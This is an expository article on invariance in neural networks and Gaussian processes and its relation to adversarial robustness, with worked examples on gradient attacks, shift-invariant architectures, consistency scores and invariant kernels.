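# Invariance in neural networks and Gaussian processes, and its relation to adversarial robustness

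## Gaussian processes, wide networks and adversarial examples

A machine-learning model is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its prediction the same. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits should recognize a 7 anywhere on the page. Engineers often build this invariance into a model so that it doesn't need training examples of the digit in every position. Invariance also matters for security. A small, deliberately chosen change to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate neural network name the wrong object. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The network's output changes when it should stay the same, so building in the right invariances might remove the problem.

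Gal and Smith (2018) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it is invariant to every transformation that the data distribution is invariant to, and if its confidence drops on inputs far from the training data. Gaussian processes matter to this argument because one can calculate their uncertainty exactly with linear algebra, and because very wide neural networks approximate them.

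### Classifiers and small perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input. An image with d pixels is a list of d numbers, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. With two classes, the classifier usually computes a single number f(x) and uses its sign as the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, and moving an input across it changes the label.

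Perturbing an input x means adding a vector η to it. The size of η is commonly measured with one of two norms. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. For a signal of four pixels, η = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an l∞ size of 0.1 and an l2 size of √0.04 = 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives the same l2 size but twice the l∞ size. When every pixel changes by ε, the l∞ size is ε however large the image is, but the l2 size is ε√d, which grows with the number of pixels d. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, a change of 0.1 in every pixel has an l2 size of 2.8.

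A perturbation is norm-bounded when its size in a stated norm is at most ε. A model has norm-bounded robustness at x when no perturbation within that bound changes its decision. This robustness is specific to both the norm and ε, since a model can be robust in one norm and fragile in another.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The paper showed that an imperceptible change to an image could alter a network's prediction. It also reported that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with different numbers of layers or different training data, so the vulnerability is not specific to one set of weights.

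Definitions of adversarial examples vary a little. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, take the worst perturbation of size at most ε and call the result adversarial if the prediction changes. Gal and Smith require confident predictions both before and after the change, and they also count "garbage" images, which look like nothing in the training data but still receive a confident label. The definition by perturbation size assumes that the true label is the same everywhere within distance ε, which is safe when the change is invisible but can be false for larger ε.

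### How gradient attacks find them

An attacker who can see inside a network can calculate the gradient of its loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that is large when the prediction is wrong, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which changing that pixel raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest use of it, the fast gradient sign method:

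η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

Each pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, people can still read the digits after a single step with ε = 0.25. That step gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success using a linear model. Suppose f(x) = w · x, with n weights of average magnitude m. The perturbation above shifts the output by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out. If all the weights have that magnitude, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.28. A classifier can therefore be robust to a lot of random noise and still misclassify an input after a perturbation no larger in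 either norm.

It is less clear whether the same account holds for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found that it did not hold. The two images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This result counts against a literal reading of the linear account, but it does not undermine the calculations about dimension. Similar calculations can apply as long as a network is roughly linear over a short distance.

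Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that small adversarial perturbations exist in random convolutional networks. Their argument starts from an input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. With high probability over the random weights, the output there is at most some constant a in absolute value, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C. Moving the input that distance along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output toward zero, changes the output at a rate of at least 2C/3. The total change is at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. This distance stays constant as the number of entries d grows, while the length of a typical image grows like √d, so the perturbation shrinks like 1/√d relative to the image. The theorem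 covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, and training could in principle change the result.

Stronger attacks take many steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) look for the perturbation that makes the loss largest within an allowed set, usually an l∞ ball. Projected gradient descent searches for it by taking repeated small gradient steps and projecting the result back into the set whenever it leaves. The attack reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around an image, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the attacked images, produced a network with more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and another with 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of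 small colour photographs. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks, so they don't rule out adversarial examples that those attacks missed.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel fully determine the process. The mean function gives the expected value at each input, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. When this covariance is high, observing the function at x narrows down its value at x′.

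Before any data arrive, the process is a prior. Conditioning on observations turns it into a posterior, which is again a Gaussian process. Let X be the training inputs, y the values observed there without noise, and x* a new input. With a prior mean of zero, the formulas that Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, use become:

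posterior mean at x* = k(x*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ y

posterior variance at x* = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x*)

Here k(X, X) is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of training inputs. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is its prior value, k(x*, x*), minus a term that depends on how strongly x* covaries with the training inputs.

One observation illustrates both formulas. A common choice of kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. Take ℓ = 1 and suppose f(1) = 1. The covariance between f(−1) and f(1) is exp(−2) = 0.135. Since k(1, 1) = 1, the posterior at x = −1 has mean 0.135 and variance 1 − 0.135² = 0.98. The prior had mean 0 and variance 1, so the observation barely changes the prediction there. At x = 0, halfway between the two points, the posterior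 mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. If the function were known to be symmetric, with f(x) = f(−x), we could use an invariant kernel, which treats x and −x as the same input. The posterior at x = −1 would then have mean 1 and variance 0.

The variance in this example is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of data near the input, and more data would reduce it. Gal and Smith contrast it with noise in the labels, as with a fair coin, where no amount of data improves on a prediction of one half. The observed values y do not appear in the variance formula, so with a fixed kernel, only the positions of the training inputs affect the variance.

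Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, give the version for noisy observations, which adds the noise variance to the diagonal of k(X, X). In the example, a noise variance of 0.1 would lower the mean at x = −1 from 0.135 to 0.123. To classify images, they treat the class labels as numbers and fit those. They concede that this is less principled than using a classification model, but it keeps the formulas exact.

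### Bayesian networks and infinite width

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training picks one setting of them. The modeller chooses a prior p(w) over the weights w, and Bayes' rule combines this prior with the data D to give the posterior p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). The prediction at x is the average of the network's output f(x, w) over that posterior. In practice, one samples several weight settings and averages the outputs of the resulting networks. Where the sampled networks disagree, the data do not determine the answer, so the disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

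Nobody can calculate the posterior of a deep network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, comes closest, and Gal and Smith call it the gold standard, but it does not scale to large datasets. Faster approximations do scale, but their uncertainty estimates are less accurate. Any experiment on a Bayesian neural network therefore tests both the idea and the approximation.

Infinite width removes that difficulty. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows. The reason is the central limit theorem. The output is a bias plus a sum of N terms, one for each hidden unit, and the terms are independent with the same distribution. If the variance of each output weight shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the sum approaches a normal distribution. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of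 inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(x) φ(x′)]

where φ(x) is the activation of one random hidden unit on input x, E is the average over that unit's weights, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the spread of the biases and weights. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by applying the argument layer by layer, each layer's kernel following from the one before. The posterior formulas above then deliver the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network exactly, without drawing a single weight. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks grew wider.

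Training by gradient descent leads to a different kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how a training step on one input x′ changes the output at another input x. The change depends on the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′), which is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs with respect to the weights θ. In a finite network, this kernel is random at the start and changes during training. They proved that at infinite width it is a fixed function that stays constant throughout training, which reduces a hard, non-convex training problem to a convex one. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this reduction as the basic idea of the theory. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that for squared loss, the prediction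 at the end of training, averaged over random starting weights, is Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y, which is the posterior mean formula with Θ in place of k.

Neal's kernel K gives the predictions of exact Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network, while the neural tangent kernel Θ gives the function that gradient descent reaches when it trains such a network. Both lead to a normal distribution at each input, but with Θ the spread reflects the random starting weights, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that in general this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The two distributions do agree if gradient descent trains only the last layer. Bortolussi and colleagues use the Bayesian limit to argue that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses tangent kernels to prove that some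 convolutional networks are fragile. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they concern different ways of fitting a network.

### Groups and orbits

Invariance is defined relative to a set of transformations, and the simplest sets to work with are groups. A group of transformations contains the one that does nothing, the result of applying any two members in turn, and an inverse for each member. Circular shifts, in which whatever leaves one end of a signal comes back at the other, are an example. In Singla and colleagues' notation, a shift by s turns (x₁, …, x_d) into (x_{s+1}, …, x_d, x₁, …, x_s), so the four-pixel signal (1, 2, 3, 4) shifted by one is (2, 3, 4, 1). The four possible shifts of this signal, by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, form a group. For instance, a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 2 is a shift by 1, and a shift by 3 undoes a shift by 1. Rotations of at most 15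 degrees do not form a group, because two in a row can exceed the limit.

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into. The orbit of (1, 0, 0, 0) has four members, one for each position of the 1. The orbit of (1, 0, 1, 0) has two, and the orbit of (1, 1, 1, 1) has one. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) says that an invariant function collapses the whole orbit to a single value.

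A function that is constant on an orbit is not necessarily constant on a ball of norm-bounded perturbations, or vice versa, because the two sets are very different. The orbit of (1, 0, 0, 0) under shifts is a few scattered points, while a ball around it contains every small change in every direction. Shifting the vector by one place changes two pixels by 1 each. This moves it an l2 distance of √2 and an l∞ distance of 1, far outside any bound meant to capture invisible changes.

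### Where invariance meets adversarial examples

Gal and Smith illustrate how invariance can protect a model with a dataset of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one for each class. An ordinary network trained on millions of sampled points can still misclassify other points on the spheres. If a model is invariant to rotation, one correctly labelled training point per sphere determines the label of every other point on it, so an attacker confined to the spheres cannot find an adversarial example. For points off the spheres, the argument relies on the model's uncertainty.

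Invariance can also bring the decision boundary closer to the data. Singla and colleagues consider two images on a grey background, one with a single white dot and one with a single black dot. With four pixels these are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). The gap between them is 2, and an ordinary linear classifier can put the boundary at the plain grey image, a distance of 1 from each. A shift-invariant linear classifier must weight every pixel equally, so it can only use the sum of the pixels. Subtracting 0.25 from each pixel of the white-dot image brings that sum to zero and reaches the boundary, at an l2 distance of 0.5. With d pixels, the gap the classifier can use falls from 2 to 2/√d, which is about 0.07 for a 784-pixel image.

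A model can be invariant to changes that alter the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish sensitivity-based adversarial examples, where a small change alters the model's prediction but not the true label, from invariance-based ones, where the change alters the true label but not the prediction. They produced invariance-based examples within the perturbation bounds for which some models were provably robust.

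## What it means for a neural network to be invariant

A neural network f is exactly invariant to a set S of transformations if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation T in S.

*Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) also requires this equality to hold for every setting of the network's weights. Invariance is then a property of the architecture, so training cannot remove it. A network can also satisfy the equality only for the weights that training produced, but testing a finite number of inputs cannot confirm that the equality holds for all inputs.

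A network f is equivariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), so that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. A program that draws an outline around a digit, rather than only naming it, should be equivariant to shifts because the outline has to move with the digit.

Approximate invariance allows the output to change a little: ‖f(T(x)) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x and every T in S. One can sometimes prove such a bound. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) starts from an exactly equivariant network and feeds it an extra signal p₀, which encodes absolute position, multiplied by a number λ. If the network has L layers and each stretches distances by at most a factor of M, the output departs from equivariance by at most 2λMᴸ‖p₀‖, which vanishes as λ goes to zero. The bound can be very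 loose in a deep network, since M = 2 and L = 10 already give a factor of 1,024.

Average-case invariance only requires that the predicted label usually stays the same when x is a random input from the data and T is a random member of S. A network that predicts the same label for 99% of random shifts passes a demanding average-case test, but an attacker would look for the 1% that change the label.

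### Scores, decisions and inner layers

In these formulas, f can be the network's scores or its final decision. A shift that lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the scores but not the decision. In a two-class problem, a drop from 0.501 to 0.499 flips the decision even though the scores barely change. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, therefore report both how often a one-pixel change alters each network's top label and how much it alters that label's probability on average.

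A network's output can be invariant even if its inner layers are not. Suppose the first layer detects horizontal and vertical strokes. Averaging each detector's responses over the whole image right after this layer would make all later layers shift invariant, but it would also erase the strokes' relative positions, so the network could no longer tell an L from a plus sign. Designers therefore keep the inner layers equivariant, so that the pattern of responses moves with the image, and discard position only near the end.

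### Invariance of the labels

A model's invariance is useful only if the true labels have it too. The condition on the labels is

p(y | x) = p(y | T(x)),

which says that transforming the input does not change the probability of any label. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, proved that under this condition, the function with the lowest worst-case loss over the transformed inputs also has the lowest ordinary loss. Invariance then costs no accuracy, given unlimited data and a model class that contains all the invariant functions.

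Labels can be invariant even when inputs appear in some positions more often than others. The 3D shapes in the ModelNet40 dataset are stored in a standard orientation, though a chair lying on its side is still a chair. Michaeli and colleagues found that a network with access to that orientation had 88.0% accuracy on the original shapes and 14.8% on randomly rotated ones. A strictly rotation-equivariant version scored 83.7% on the original shapes and 83.6% on the rotated ones. The first network had learned a regularity in how people stored the shapes, which helped only when the test shapes were stored the same way.

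### Architectures that give exact invariance

Convolution applies the same small calculation at every position. Suppose a filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, then replaces negative results with zero. With circular padding, the right-hand neighbour of the last pixel is the first one, so the four-pixel signal (1, 2, 3, 4) gives the responses (0, 0, 0, 3). Shifting the signal by one place gives (2, 3, 4, 1), whose responses are (0, 0, 3, 0). The responses shift with the signal, so the layer is equivariant. Global average pooling then replaces the responses with their mean, which is 0.75 in both cases. Any later layers receive identical inputs, so the whole network is invariant to circular shifts, whatever its weights.

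Group-equivariant convolution, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, extends this idea to other groups. Gandikota and colleagues describe how it works for quarter-turns. The layer rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, applies the same convolution to each copy, rotates each result back, and adds the four results. If the original image is rotated by 90 degrees, the layer works with the same four copies in a different order, and the sum is the old result rotated by 90 degrees. In practice, programmers get the same effect by rotating the filters. Such layers can be stacked, and pooling over all positions at the end makes the output invariant. The guarantee is exact because a quarter-turn maps a square pixel grid onto itself.

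Averaging over the orbit works with any network at all. For a group of n transformations, define

F(x) = (1/n) [f(T₁(x)) + … + f(Tₙ(x))].

Replacing x with another member of its orbit only reorders the sum, so F is exactly invariant even if f is not. The transformations must form a group for this to work. If F averages over rotations of −15, 0 and 15 degrees, then turning the input by 15 degrees changes the average to one over 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The method needs n passes through the network. Averaging over all circular shifts of a 224 × 224 pixel image would take 50,176 passes, and averaging over all rotations would take infinitely many. Averaging over a random sample of transformations takes fewer passes but makes F only approximately invariant.

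Gandikota and colleagues choose one representative from the orbit and give only that to the network, so they don't need to list the orbit. For circular shifts, a simple rule is to shift the signal until its largest pixel comes first. Both (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1) become (4, 1, 2, 3), so the network gives them the same output. For photographs, they rotate the image until its average brightness gradient points upwards, using a formula that gives the angle in one step. This rule needs a tie-breaker when the gradient is zero.

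Near-ties are also a problem for the largest-pixel rule. It leaves (1, 0.99, 0, 0) unchanged, but raising the second pixel by 0.02 gives (1, 1.01, 0, 0), which the rule turns into (1.01, 0, 0, 1). A tiny change to the image therefore gives the network a very different input, even though the system as a whole is still exactly invariant to shifts.

### Training that encourages invariance

Data augmentation trains a network on transformed copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. It needs no special architecture and works for transformations that do not form a group, but it does not guarantee invariance. Gandikota and colleagues tested a network trained on rotated images by rotating a sample image through 360 degrees. The probability the network gave to the true label still varied a good deal with the angle.

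Azulay and Weiss explain this by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant classifier treats any pattern and its shifted copy alike, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training set. In their account, augmentation produces partial invariance. The training images are a biased sample, so the network remains sensitive to shifts of images that do not share the bias.

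Another approach is to penalise the network during training when its output changes along a transformation. The earliest of these methods, tangent propagation, comes from Patrice Simard and colleagues. Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Backpropagation*, describe it as follows. Write g(x, θ) for the input after a transformation of strength θ, with g(x, 0) = x. If the prediction p does not change for small θ, its derivative with respect to θ must be zero at θ = 0. By the chain rule, that derivative is

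∇ₓp(x) · t, where t = ∂g(x, θ)/∂θ at θ = 0.

The tangent vector t is the direction in which the transformation starts to move the image. It depends only on the image and the transformation, so the programmer can calculate it before training. The training loss then includes a term proportional to a power of the size of the network's derivative along t, such as the square.

For example, adding θ to every pixel of a four-pixel signal changes its brightness and has the tangent vector (1, 1, 1, 1). For a linear output w · x, the derivative with respect to θ is the sum of the four weights, so the penalty pushes that sum toward zero. When the sum is zero, brightness changes of any size do not affect the output. For a non-linear network, the penalty constrains only the response to very small transformations, so a zero derivative for rotation does little to ensure invariance to a rotation of 30 degrees.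 Training time also grows with the number of transformations, and training with five of them took six times as long as ordinary training.

Later methods changed the direction or the size of the step. Demyanov and colleagues replaced the tangent vector with the gradient of the loss, the same direction that gradient attacks use, which removes the need to name a transformation in advance. Yang and colleagues penalise the change over a whole range of transformations. One of their penalties is

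max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over all allowed transformed versions x′ of x.

A version that takes less compute averages over random draws of x′. A network whose worst-case penalty was exactly zero on every possible input would be invariant on the stated range. Training only makes the penalty small on the training examples, so these methods encourage invariance but do not guarantee it. Encouraging invariance can still work better than guaranteeing it if the guarantee covers the wrong transformations. On small rotations and shifts, the penalised networks outperformed several specialised architectures. One of those architectures was equivariant only to quarter-turns, reflections and shifts, while the test used rotations of up to 30 degrees.

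### Why ordinary convolutional networks are not shift invariant

A convolutional network is guaranteed to be exactly invariant to translation only if it uses circular padding and global pooling and applies its filters at every position. Most practical networks violate at least one of these conditions.

Stride usually disrupts shift invariance the most. To save computation, a layer with stride 2 keeps only every second response. In the example above, the responses were (0, 0, 0, 3) before the shift and (0, 0, 3, 0) after it. Keeping the first and third positions leaves (0, 0) and (0, 3), whose averages are 0 and 1.5. Shifting by two places instead of one would leave the average at 0. Singla and colleagues note that a network with circular padding and global pooling is invariant to shifts by any multiple of the product of its strides. Azulay and Weiss report a product of 60 for InceptionResNetV2,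 so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 of the possible two-dimensional shifts.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, followed this loss through the layers of VGG, a standard convolutional network, on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. For each layer, he compared the features of a shifted image with the shifted features of the original. The two matched perfectly up to the first subsampling step. After that, they matched only for shifts that were multiples of 2 pixels, and each later subsampling step doubled that number. VGG has five such steps, so the final multiple is 32. Circularly shifting a 32-pixel-wide image by 32 pixels leaves it unchanged, so the architecture guarantees no invariance to shifts that change the image, and any such invariance in the final output must come from training.

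In signal processing, this effect is known as aliasing. If the responses vary too quickly from one position to the next, samples taken at every second position misrepresent them. Azulay and Weiss proved that global pooling remains invariant after subsampling if the responses contain no frequency above half the sampling rate. To reduce aliasing, Zhang blurs the responses just before subsampling them. His example is the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max-pooling, which keeps the larger pixel of each pair, gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and after a one-pixel shift it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). With blurring, the results are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The two outputs still differ, but both now average 0.75.

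Adaptive polyphase sampling instead keeps whichever grid of positions has the most energy. On the responses (0, 0, 0, 3), it keeps the second and fourth, and on (0, 0, 3, 0), it keeps the first and third. Both choices leave (0, 3), which averages 1.5.

Zero padding causes a smaller error at the edges. If the padding gives the last pixel a neighbour of 0, the average response to (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1, and after a shift by two places it is 1.25. A fully connected last layer causes a larger error, because it has a separate weight for every position. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it turns (0, 0, 0, 3) into 12 and (0, 0, 3, 0) into 9. AlexNet, an early image classifier, ends with such a layer, while most later convolutional networks use global pooling.

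Global pooling alone does not fully remove the shift sensitivity that stride causes. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that adding global pooling to VGG made the network much less sensitive to shifts, but accuracy still peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling stride and dipped in between.

Vision transformers have related problems. They cut the image into square patches and process each patch as a unit, which amounts to a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, list the other obstacles. The usual positional encoding adds a different signal to each patch based on its position, so even a shift by a whole patch changes the result. Standard attention and non-linear activations also break equivariance for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Their design removes the positional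 encoding, filters out high frequencies around each activation and subsampling step, and uses a form of attention whose weights are sums over all positions and so don't change when the image shifts.

### The consistency score

Zhang also introduced the usual measure of shift invariance. The consistency score is the probability that a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of the same image:

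consistency = Pr[ŷ(T(x)) = ŷ(T′(x))],

where ŷ is the predicted label, x a random test image, and T and T′ two random shifts. Some researchers compare one shifted image with the original instead. The score is an average-case measure of decisions, so it ignores changes in the scores that leave the label alone.

A high score doesn't show that a classifier is good, since a network that gives every image the same label scores 100%. With ten equally common classes, two unrelated guesses agree 10% of the time, so the baseline is 10% rather than zero. Singla and colleagues found scores between 16% and 21% for fully connected networks on MNIST, which is not far above chance. In a convolutional network with very large filters, they raised the score from 18% to 98% just by increasing the circular padding.

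A network's measured invariance also depends on how the image is shifted. In 2018, Azulay and Weiss moved images by one pixel and counted how often the top label changed. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, it changed 14% of the time when they moved a cropping window over a larger photograph and 29% of the time when they moved a small photograph across a black background. For a ResNet50 from a different software package, the rates were 6% and 20%.

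Larger networks have scored higher on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, Zhang measured 78% for AlexNet and above 85% for the other convolutional networks he tested. Blurring before subsampling raised ResNet50's score by up to 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by up to 0.9 points, while doubling the number of layers raised the score by only 0.6. In 2021, Singla and colleagues measured 83.5% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and 87.2% for a comparable convolutional network.

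Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on circularly shifted ImageNet images. They compared the original network with versions that used adaptive sampling or their own alias-free design.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| XCiT-Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
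| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Adaptive sampling makes a network exactly invariant to shifts by whole pixels, as intended, but much less invariant to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The alias-free version is nearly invariant to both kinds of shift, with almost no loss of accuracy, but training the small model took 487 hours instead of 69.

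The larger XCiT is more consistent than the smaller one with the same design, so scale and accuracy seem to help, but they have not solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested large pretrained models, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the model's internal representation for about 40% of test images.

Two results from 2026 agree with the table. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) apply the idea of choosing a representative inside the network, by describing each layer's features relative to a reference point that moves with the image. They report 100% consistency on three collections of small images. Michaeli and colleagues found that random circular shifts reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 68.8% for XCiT-Nano, but left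 it at 70.6% for the alias-free version. XCiT-Nano's loss of 1.7 points is small given that it changes its label on roughly one image in six, so many of those changes must replace a wrong label with another wrong label or with the right one. The loss is far larger when an attacker picks the shift.

### Hard cases for the definition

A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A network that is exactly invariant to all rotations must give both the same label, so it misclassifies at least one of them. The network meets the definition of invariance, but this rotation changes the correct label.

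Requiring invariance only for rotations of up to 30 degrees still forces a 6 and a 9 to have the same label. If f(T(x)) = f(x) holds for every image and every such rotation, then six rotations of 30 degrees turn the 6 into a 9 without changing the label. Yang and colleagues avoid this by requiring invariance only on images that the data distribution can produce, and by assuming that the sets of rotated versions do not overlap. If no digit in the data lies on its side, for example, invariance is not required at that step. Approximate invariance also avoids the problem, because six small changes in the scores can add up to a different label.

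When a camera moves sideways, the image loses part of the scene at one edge and gains a new part at the other. These shifts have no inverse, because the lost part cannot be recovered from the new image, so they do not form a group. A one-pixel shift does not change the label, but a large one can remove the object from the image, so a sensible invariance requirement has to specify how far the image may move.

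Circular shifts form a group, so the exact guarantees cover them, but cameras don't produce circularly shifted images. Shifman and Weiss found that realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool networks built for circular shifts 11% of the time. Strict circular invariance may also discard useful information. When Michaeli and colleagues restored the positional encoding in the alias-free XCiT-Nano, accuracy on unshifted images rose from 70.6% to 71.4%. They suggest that natural images are not quite symmetric under circular shifts, because of what happens at their borders.

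Rotating an image by a few degrees places the new pixels between the old ones, so software has to interpolate, usually by averaging neighbours. Shifting (0, 1, 0, 0) left by half a pixel in this way gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and a second half-pixel shift gives (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25). A single whole-pixel shift gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Two half-pixel shifts therefore do not equal one whole-pixel shift, so the interpolated shifts lack the group structure that the exact methods rely on. Michaeli and Soudry use a different interpolation that preserves this structure, but their theory then covers only shifts made in that way.

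Rotating a pixel image is inexact, and the effect on accuracy is measurable. Gandikota and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with their rule for choosing one rotation of each image. It scored 88.0% on upright images and 84.1% on average over all angles, whereas an ordinary network scored 94.0% and 40.1%. If rotation were exact, the network trained with the rule would have had two equal scores. The problem does not arise for 3D point clouds, because rotating one only multiplies its coordinates by a matrix.

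## What it means for a Gaussian process to be invariant

A trained neural network is a single function, so one can check whether it is invariant to a transformation T by comparing its outputs at x and T(x). A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and T can leave that distribution unchanged while changing nearly every function drawn from it. A model with only this weaker property can still give different predictions for x and T(x).

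### Invariant distributions and invariant functions

A kernel is stationary if k(x + s, x′ + s) = k(x, x′) for every shift s. The squared exponential kernel is stationary because it depends only on the distance between the two inputs. If we draw a function from a zero-mean Gaussian process with this kernel and shift it along the line, the shifted function is exactly as likely as the original, but it is a different function, with its peaks in different places. Only a constant function stays the same under every shift.

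The same is true of sign flips. Replacing x with −x and x′ with −x′ leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the mirror image of a function is as likely as the function itself. But a typical function is still far from symmetric. With a lengthscale of 1, the correlation between f(1) and f(−1) is only 0.135, which is why observing f(1) = 1 barely changed the prediction at −1 in the earlier example.

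Writing Tx for T(x), the two conditions on the kernel are:

invariant distribution: k(Tx, Tx′) = k(x, x′)

invariant functions: k(Tx, x′) = k(x, x′)

An invariant distribution only requires the kernel to stay the same when T is applied to both inputs. For every function to be invariant, the kernel must stay the same when T is applied to just one of them. Here, an invariant kernel is one that meets this stricter condition.

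### The theorem on sampled functions

*Argumentwise invariant kernels for the approximation of invariant functions* (Ginsbourger, Bay and colleagues, 2012) introduced these kernels for finite groups. *Invariances of random fields paths, with applications in Gaussian Process Regression* (Ginsbourger, Roustant and Durrande, 2013) proved a more general theorem. For a process with mean zero and finite variance, f(Tx) = f(x) holds with probability 1 at every x if and only if k(Tx, x′) = k(x, x′) for every x and x′.

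The proof is short. The variance of the difference between the two values is

Var[f(Tx) − f(x)] = k(Tx, Tx) − 2k(Tx, x) + k(x, x).

If the kernel is invariant, we can replace every Tx on the right with x, and the terms cancel. The difference then has mean zero and variance zero, so it is zero with probability 1. Conversely, if f(Tx) and f(x) are equal with probability 1, they have the same covariance with any value f(x′), so k(Tx, x′) = k(x, x′).

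The proof requires a zero mean but not a normal distribution. A mean function that differed between x and Tx would break the invariance even if the kernel were invariant.

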